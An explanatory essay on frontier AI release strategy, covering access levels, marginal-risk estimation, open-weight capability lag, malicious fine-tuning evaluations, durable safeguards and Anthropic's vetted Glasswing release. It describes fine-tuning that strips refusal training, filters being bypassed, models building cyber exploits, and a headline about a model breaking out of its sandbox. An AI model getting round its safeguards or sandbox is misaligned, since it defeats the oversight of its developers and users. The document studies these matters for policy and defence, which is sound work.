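# How widely to release a frontier AI model: competition, cultural influence and levels of access

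## What levels of access can a developer choose between?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, train these models at great expense and must then decide who may use them, in what form and how soon. They have more options than the "open or closed" choice that public debate tends to present. A developer can keep a model inside the company, let anyone download it together with the data and code behind it, or choose one of several arrangements in between, which differ in what users can do and how much control the developer keeps.

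A frontier model is stored as a very large file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and strong enough computers can run, copy and alter the model. They usually alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model its own record format, while someone else might use it to stop a model from refusing certain requests.

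Instead of handing over the model's weights, a developer can offer hosted access. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and people send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model.

Developers build some safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. They run others on the server, where they scan requests and answers with filters, keep logs, check accounts and cap how much each customer can ask. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, which fine-tuning can weaken or remove.

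### From the company's own staff to the open internet

The narrowest level of access is internal deployment, where only the developer's staff and systems use the model for real work. Moonshot AI used an early version of Kimi K3, its large 2026 model, this way during development. According to Moonshot's launch announcement, that version did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Outsiders cannot examine a model at this stage and may not know that it exists.

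With vetted access, the developer hosts the model for people or organisations it has checked. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life scientists who apply through two verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from these sessions for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

General access opens a hosted model to the public, normally behind safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model open to paying subscribers and developers, with filters that check for risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. A weaker model often answers those requests instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research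 tasks, and an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 depending on the subject, answers instead.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies the training examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the altered copy without releasing the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) listed the closed-weight models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as open to fine-tuning in early 2025. It also warned that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training even when the developer keeps the weights and the customer means no harm. Allowing fine-tuning is therefore a bigger step than it looks. The developer can still vet the examples and shut the altered model down, but it has let customers change the safeguards trained into the weights.

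Up to this point the developer can still monitor what people do with the model, change the model or its filters at any time, and cut off one customer or all of them. For example, according to its notices, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026 and later restored it to a set of US organisations, once the US government had lifted export controls and given its approval.

A developer that releases a model's weights for download loses all three powers over every copy already downloaded. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, other developers may modify, fine-tune and host the model without relying on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot could take down the official file, which would make the model harder for new users to get,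 but existing copies would keep running. DeepSeek acknowledged the difference between releasing weights and hosting a model in a policy summary that it posted on 3 December 2026 and that was gone from its website the next day. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the company treats weights and hosted service as separate channels and, before publishing a model, tests it without the service's protections.

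Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, though many people would call it open-source. NVIDIA, which lists the model in its catalogue, gives the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed, so users can run and alter K3 but cannot retrace how Moonshot made it or check what went into it. Full publication means releasing the training data, code and documentation along with the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave two language models of the early 2020s as examples, GPT-J and BLOOM. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, built GPT-J and published its training dataset, the Pile. BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, built BLOOM in the open. Both groups were founded on a principle of openness. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues complain that the term "open source" is misused, while others are working on a formal definition.

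### The gradient and structured access

Irene Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, based her gradient on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Its six positions are fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. She uses "hosted access" narrowly, to mean a simple interface for typing a request and reading an answer, while an API allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning. More open access makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. She also found that after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, closed and limited releases became more common, especially for powerful models from large companies.

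Solaiman treated the choice between gated and public access as separate from the choice of technical channel, since a developer can vet both the users of an API and the people who download weights. She considered vetted downloads unreliable because a researcher can pass the file to a colleague without the developer knowing, but she still thought a gate was worth having as an obstacle.

A year earlier, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, had argued in *Structured Access* (2022) for staying in the hosted half of the scale. He observed that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use to write an essay or sort messages. A developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information.

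Shevlane argues that a developer cannot share some "how to" knowledge and hold back only the dangerous part, because users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot. A developer also cannot take information back once it turns out to be harmful, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

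Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed keyword extraction, banned spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the rules by altering the model or building their own version of it. The staged release of GPT-2 does not meet this definition, because OpenAI held back the larger sizes but published the smaller ones with no controls on modification. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure. He also considered building controls into downloaded copies, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but called this an uphill struggle.

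An obvious objection is that all this lets the developer decide who gets what. Shevlane replies first that publishing weights doesn't democratise decisions about the technology, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. His second reply is that wide availability doesn't always help the weak. When handcuffs become cheap and plentiful, for example, the police still hold the power to arrest. Both points seem right, but they don't show that the developer should hold the power instead. Shevlane concedes this, since his remedy is to embed access decisions in rules set by governments or independent bodies, and the objection stands wherever such rules are missing.

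### Why a free download may be usable by few

A model's place on the gradient shows what the developer has made available, but not who can use it. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, addresses this by dividing access into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a person needs to run or adapt a model. Technical usability covers the interface, the skill required, the licence, and any limits by age or country. Utility covers whether the model does what a given person needs, including which languages it handles, whether it accepts images, and how long a text it can take in.

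Running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware. One estimate puts the price of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, at about $25,000, and that of the newer H200, with 141 gigabytes, at about $32,000. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, or weights, needs at least eight H100s in a compressed form and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs. Those GPUs would cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3 needs eight H200s, which would cost about $256,000.

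Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as that Llama model. Moonshot stores most of them at roughly four bits (half a byte) each, which gives 1.4 terabytes. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, puts the published file at 1.56 terabytes. K3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which means it uses only about 104 billion parameters to process each word or word fragment. This saves computation but little memory, because the next fragment may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory. Twelve H200s hold about 1.69 terabytes, so the weights fit but leave little memory for running the model.

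*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's deployment report on Hugging Face, describes a working installation of Kimi K3 on sixteen H200 GPUs across two servers. At the 2025 price, the GPUs alone would cost about $512,000. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that running the model would take twelve to sixteen H200s and cost 100 to 200 million yen in total, which an individual could not afford but a company or research institute might. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators in its model card, as quoted by Spheron.

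Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* concluded from figures like these that most consumers will never experience what K3 can do. That is fair if it means running one's own copy, but less convincing about use in general. Cloud companies can host the model and sell access by the request, customers can rent GPUs by the hour instead of buying them, and Raymond noted that volunteers had posted compressed versions soon after the release. The cost probably excludes hobbyists and poorer university groups far more than it excludes a government agency or a well-funded criminal gang.

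Publishing the weights matters less than one might expect on the other two axes. A closed model with a free chat page can reach people who couldn't install a model themselves, including unskilled wrongdoers. Solaiman and colleagues found the four models they compared broadly similar in utility. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3 had far more listed languages than Llama 3.1, which had eight. Only the closed-weight models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepted images.

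### Several settings, and what pulls on them

A single scale from closed to open therefore looks too simple. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) object that the word "spectrum" suggests benefits and risks both increase with openness, for every part of a model and every use. They prefer to separate which part of the model a developer shares, what people may do with it (query, inspect or fine-tune it), and which group gets permission. For example, a developer might let an auditor inspect the inner workings of a model that the public can only query.

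Anthropic's releases of November 2026 show that a developer can adjust access settings independently. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, with different safeguards for different users. According to Help Net Security, business customers outside the cyber verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, but they don't get general use of the model. A developer can also adjust how strict the filters are. Anthropic reported about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version.

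Developers also choose when to release a model, separately from how much access to give. OpenAI released GPT-2's four sizes over nine months, while Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A schedule only helps if the developer can keep to it. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also planned to host first and publish later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

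Wider access keeps a few rich companies from holding all the power over a technology that many people depend on. It also lets outside researchers find faults that the developer missed or had no reason to look for, and lets people adapt a model to languages and trades that the developer neglected. Those who run their own copy can keep sensitive data in-house and don't have to worry that the model will suddenly change or become unavailable.

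Other considerations favour narrow access. A wider release reaches more people who want to do harm. A developer cannot recall published weights if a danger emerges later. When people run a model privately, neither its developer nor a government can see what they use it for. Competitors can also study and build on whatever a developer publishes, which gives a company a commercial reason to hold back even when it sees no danger.

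## How is the added risk of wider access estimated?

Some of the harm that follows a model's release would have happened anyway, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older models that anyone can download. A developer assessing wider access therefore has to estimate how much harm it would add, which researchers call marginal risk.

Some earlier work ranked levels of access instead. In December 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, published a matrix comparing several kinds of risk, including malicious use, across levels of access from fully closed to fully open. The institute concluded that risk broadly grows with access. A developer can use such a matrix to see which dangers depend on access, but not to estimate how much risk a particular model would add. A weak model with public weights may well add less than a strong one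 behind an API.

### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, some of which publish open-weight models themselves. For any given kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
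2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, since defences change too and the models may help to improve them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

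To show that publishing a model's weights adds risk, an analyst has to compare it with a baseline, such as the world as it stands or the same model offered through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating the API as perfectly safe, because the safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail.

In one of their two cases, Kapoor and colleagues looked at sexually explicit images of real people, altered without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image models still added to the risk, because someone with little skill could now produce images of a chosen person. There were already several documented incidents. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop the models from spreading, though platforms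 can act against the images and against models tailored to make them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

Their other case was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input until it breaks, and defenders used the same tools to find flaws first. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for this. They said their judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved.

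By late 2026 the evidence on cyber had changed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), built complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test using flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders in April, succeeded in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 of computing at Zhipu's prices.

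Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so their account deserves some caution. But they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and they cite a US government assessment from the same month that ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The 2024 judgement of low risk was reasonable for that year's models, but a developer can't reuse it for a much stronger model without repeating the steps.

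Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven existing studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. For example, researchers had shown that open-weight models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but such information is also on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding what a biological attack requires. Those studies tested the models available at the time, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

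Even a complete assessment isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because the framework leaves out the benefits of publishing weights and the drawbacks of withholding them, and it covers only dangers that people have already identified.

### When does a release help defenders more than attackers?

Four years earlier, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), then at Oxford, had asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. They had the dispute over GPT-2 in mind and counted trained weights among the things a researcher might publish, so their reasoning also applies to model releases.

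A publication helps attackers who can use it and couldn't have got the same knowledge otherwise. The least skilled attackers can't use it and the most skilled could get the knowledge anyway, so the largest gains go to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". What the developer publishes affects who falls into this zone. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while ready-made code helps people who couldn't have written it. Weights are most useful to those who can't afford to train a similar model, so a competent criminal group might gain a great deal from them, while a government with its own frontier laboratory would gain little.

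Publication helps defenders when it tells them something new, enough people work on a remedy, an effective remedy exists, and the remedy can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

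Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has no vaccine. When no vaccine or treatment is in prospect, knowing how to make a pathogen helps attackers but does little for anyone else. Even a successful vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people one at a time. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

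This is a good reason to treat cyber and biological risks separately, though the advantage of software defenders is smaller than it first appears. A patch protects only those who have installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A patch still fixes the flaw permanently once installed, but software companies now have less time to deliver it, and equipment that rarely gets updates stays exposed for longer.

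Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has generally defended them, reconsidered their cyber risk in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". He thought the wave marked when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Both readings are possible, because attackers learn about a flaw when it is disclosed, but somebody also gets the chance to fix it. We can't tell from the number of disclosures alone whether attackers or defenders are gaining, or how much of the change comes from open-weight models.

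Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no update will stop people from recognising each other by voice. A detector might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everybody's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. A single general-purpose model could help defenders with software while helping attackers with fraud, so an analyst needs to estimate each threat separately before adding them up.

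### A worked estimate

These considerations fit into a simple formula:

**added harm = (monthly harm enabled − monthly harm prevented) × months until equal capability is available elsewhere**

The months matter because a developer's choice makes less difference once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights would enable 10 units of harm a month and prevent 4, while general access with safeguards would enable 1 and prevent 3. Open weights would prevent slightly more harm because defenders could run the model on confidential systems and no filter would block their security work.

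| Invented example | Enabled per month | Prevented per month | Net per month | Total over 4 months | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 10 | 4 | +6 | +24 | +72 |
| General access | 1 | 3 | −2 | −8 | −24 |

Publishing the weights adds 24 units of harm if an equal model appears elsewhere after four months and 72 if it takes a year. General access reduces harm by 8 units in the four-month case and 24 in the one-year case. Choosing open weights over general access therefore results in 32 more units of harm if the equal model takes four months and 96 more if it takes a year.

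The length of the window affects how much net harm or benefit a release causes, but not whether it is harmful or beneficial overall. If others will soon have the same capability, a harmful release should do less damage, but it will still be harmful. If a release prevents more harm than it enables, a long lead over competitors is a reason to offer access sooner, because nobody else will provide the same protection in the meantime.

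Whether publishing the weights increases or reduces total harm depends on the two monthly rates, which nobody has measured well. In this example, publishing would reduce total harm if open weights prevented 11 units a month instead of 4. People who agree on every published benchmark can still disagree about a release if they differ on how quickly defenders will adopt the model.

The formula also assumes constant rates, but attackers need time to learn what a model can do, and a flaw that defenders fix in the first month stays fixed for years. It counts nothing after the window closes, because attackers could then use another model. That reasoning holds only if the other model would have appeared without the release. If its developer caught up by studying the published weights, the release contributed to whatever attackers do with that model.

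Averages can mislead too, because very different risks can have the same expected harm. Ten units of harm a month might mean a steady stream of fraud, or a one in 10,000 chance each month of a disaster causing 100,000 units of harm. A developer can observe the fraud and respond to it, but the disaster may come without warning. Cyber risk includes a good deal of steady harm, while the worst biological risks are mostly rare disasters. Since a developer can't recall published weights, it seems sensible to be more cautious about a rare disaster than the average alone would suggest.

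### How long is the window?

For somebody planning an attack, another company's hosted model is a poor substitute if its safeguards work. The added risk therefore usually depends on how long an equally capable open-weight model takes to appear, which has been measured.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far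 as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. The gap on cyber had narrowed, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months across general capabilities. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to test how much the comparison depended on chance. An open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months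 when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

The trend is less clear than the size of the gap. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind overall, while AISI found that they were catching up on cyber. Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. Lyptus Research estimated about 5.7 months, as reported by The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from cyber benchmarks and placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

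All these figures have weaknesses, some of which may understate the gap and others overstate it. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers couldn't prepare for, and because companies don't always release their best closed models. AISI thinks it probably slightly understated what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, makes the related criticism that standardised tests run every model in the same simple set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

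An average also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability when it came out. AISI's comparison didn't cover that jump, and the institute said its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would make a similar one. Later evidence is mixed. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, only about four months after Mythos Preview, and nearly matched it on the Chrome test but was further behind on Barry's broader index.

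Later tests show the same uncertainty. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, on two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another. There, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 to $3 each, while OpenAI's cost $17 to $46.

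In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network that its builders had hardened and given no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. So the result doesn't mean that these models could break into any well-defended company. It does show a new capability in closed models, and it is unknown how soon an open-weight model will match it.

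Four to seven months is still a reasonable planning figure for a leading developer. With the invented rates above, publishing the weights would add between 24 and 42 units of harm in that time. The figure is much less useful to a company that already trails the frontier. For a company like Zhipu, the window ends when another developer publishes an equally good model, which can happen very quickly. In Epoch's data, Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher, on 20 April. The window for GLM-5.1 was therefore about two weeks on general capability, so even a high monthly rate of harm would have produced a small total.

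### What if every release adds only a little?

Small additions like this can accumulate across releases. Each developer in a close race can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people can already download. Once one developer publishes its model, the next compares its own with that one and says the same. If, again with invented numbers, a government accepts 5 units of added harm per release and each new model adds 4 compared with the last, every release passes, but ten releases add 40 units in total.

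One proposed remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, either what people could do on a set date or a set level of capability, instead of with the latest model on the market. In the example, the first release would pass with 4 units, and the second would fail because it would bring the total to 8.

Shevlane and Dafoe defend a similar idea. They think a researcher considering a risky publication should ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. They would exclude two common excuses for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the work adds only slightly to what is already out. Their approach conflicts with the formula, which counts the months until others catch up and so estimates less added risk when competitors will soon release similar models.

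I think the two approaches answer different questions.

 

The formula estimates what one developer's decision will change, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. A fixed baseline shows how far the total risk has risen, which a government or industry body needs to know when it sets a limit for everybody. But a company that applies a fixed baseline alone might withhold a model that would have made no difference, and an old baseline becomes unrealistic as defences improve along with the models. Publishing both figures would avoid most of the confusion, since readers could compare the small increase from one release with the large total increase.

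### Testing weights before publication

A developer can't judge an open-weight model by how it behaves at release, because other people will alter it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous OpenAI's open-weight language model, gpt-oss, could become in the hands of a capable adversary. They fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at harmful tasks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and then measured how well it performed them.

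For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with other open-weight models and with closed ones.

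The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the "High" level of biological and cyber capability in the company's safety policy. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

The study used both kinds of baseline. The "High" level stays fixed whatever competitors do, while the best available open-weight model changes every few months. A developer that compared its model only with other open-weight models could justify a long series of small increases in risk. The fixed level guards against that as long as the company doesn't move it.

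The result was reassuring partly because the model's capabilities were modest. The larger version of gpt-oss scored about 141 on Epoch's index, while an open-weight model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored about 146. A company releasing the world's most capable open-weight model couldn't expect the same test to give a similarly reassuring result.

OpenAI's "worst case" test was demanding, because its staff had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match. But it doesn't show the worst that could ever happen, since people will keep the weights for years and combine them with better tools. The amount of computing allowed when the model is used also makes a large difference. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder reported, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens (the word fragments a model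 reads and writes), and about 10.5 hours when the limit was ten million. A developer that tests with a low limit may badly underestimate its model.

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method. DeepSeek's policy is to test without its service's protections. This is a weaker check because it shows what users can do with the weights as published, but not what they could do after modifying them. Outsiders can also run tests, but often only after the release. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's tests both appeared in September 2026, the month after Zhipu released the model. By then the findings could help defenders prepare but could no longer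 affect the decision to release.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Tests of this kind would give better results if models kept some protection after other people modified their weights. Ordinary refusal training doesn't provide such lasting protection, and AISI saw only occasional refusals even from unmodified open-weight models.

Filtering the training data is a more promising approach. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, whereas a model trained on filtered data never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training, with no noticeable loss of other abilities.

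The same study found an important gap in the method. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with a search tool or the right documents could make up for part of what the model lacks. The study's models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large, and a bigger model may be able to infer more of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter left in.

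Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Only a small part of biology deals with making pathogens more dangerous, and most users will never need it. But finding software flaws takes the same understanding of code as writing good software. A developer that filtered out everything useful to hackers would end up with a poor programming assistant, and defenders would lose as much as attackers. The most durable safeguard available therefore helps most in biology, where defending after the fact is hardest, and much less against the cyber capabilities that drove the concern about GLM-5.3.

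Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer trains the model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability either fail or damage the whole model. Early results were encouraging, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes in how researchers ran the tests could make the protection look much weaker. Tamper resistance is hard to prove because an attacker needs only one method that works and has unlimited time to look for it on a private copy.

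In the formula, a durable safeguard lowers the monthly harm that open weights enable, and keeps it lower for as long as people use the model. If data filtering cut the invented figure of 10 units a month to 5 and left the 4 units of prevention unchanged, the added harm over four months would fall from 24 units to 4. But a developer must choose what to filter before training begins, when it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be. Adding the protection later would mean training the model again.

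## What does limiting a model to vetted users achieve?

Developers who begin with a narrow release usually hope to give the people who maintain important software time to find and repair its flaws before attackers have an equally good model. They usually also want a trial, in which a small group of users runs into the model's faults before millions of people do.

These aims call for different users. To use the extra time, defenders must be able to repair widely used software before rivals catch up. A trial works best when the early users resemble the later ones, including those who will try to abuse the model, but vetting is meant to keep those people out. Anthropic has published enough about Project Glasswing, a narrow release, to check how far it achieved either aim.

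### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

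Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Meanwhile, it would test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model, aiming eventually to offer Mythos-class models to everyone.

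In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to offer such a model to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

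A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners on the same day. For the public version, Anthropic added filters, run by separate AI systems, that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also sent it suspected attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. The partners' version had no such filter for cybersecurity requests.

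The public had waited nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic may have nearly finished its new safeguards when it wrote the June statement, but outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved in that last week.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement since, apart from an interruption in June, when a US export order took both models offline. Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November.

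In April, vetting gave a few organisations a model that nobody else could use, but since June it has mostly removed filters from a model that anyone can pay for. Outside the filtered subjects, the vetted and public versions perform similarly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

### Many flaws found, far fewer repaired

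According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

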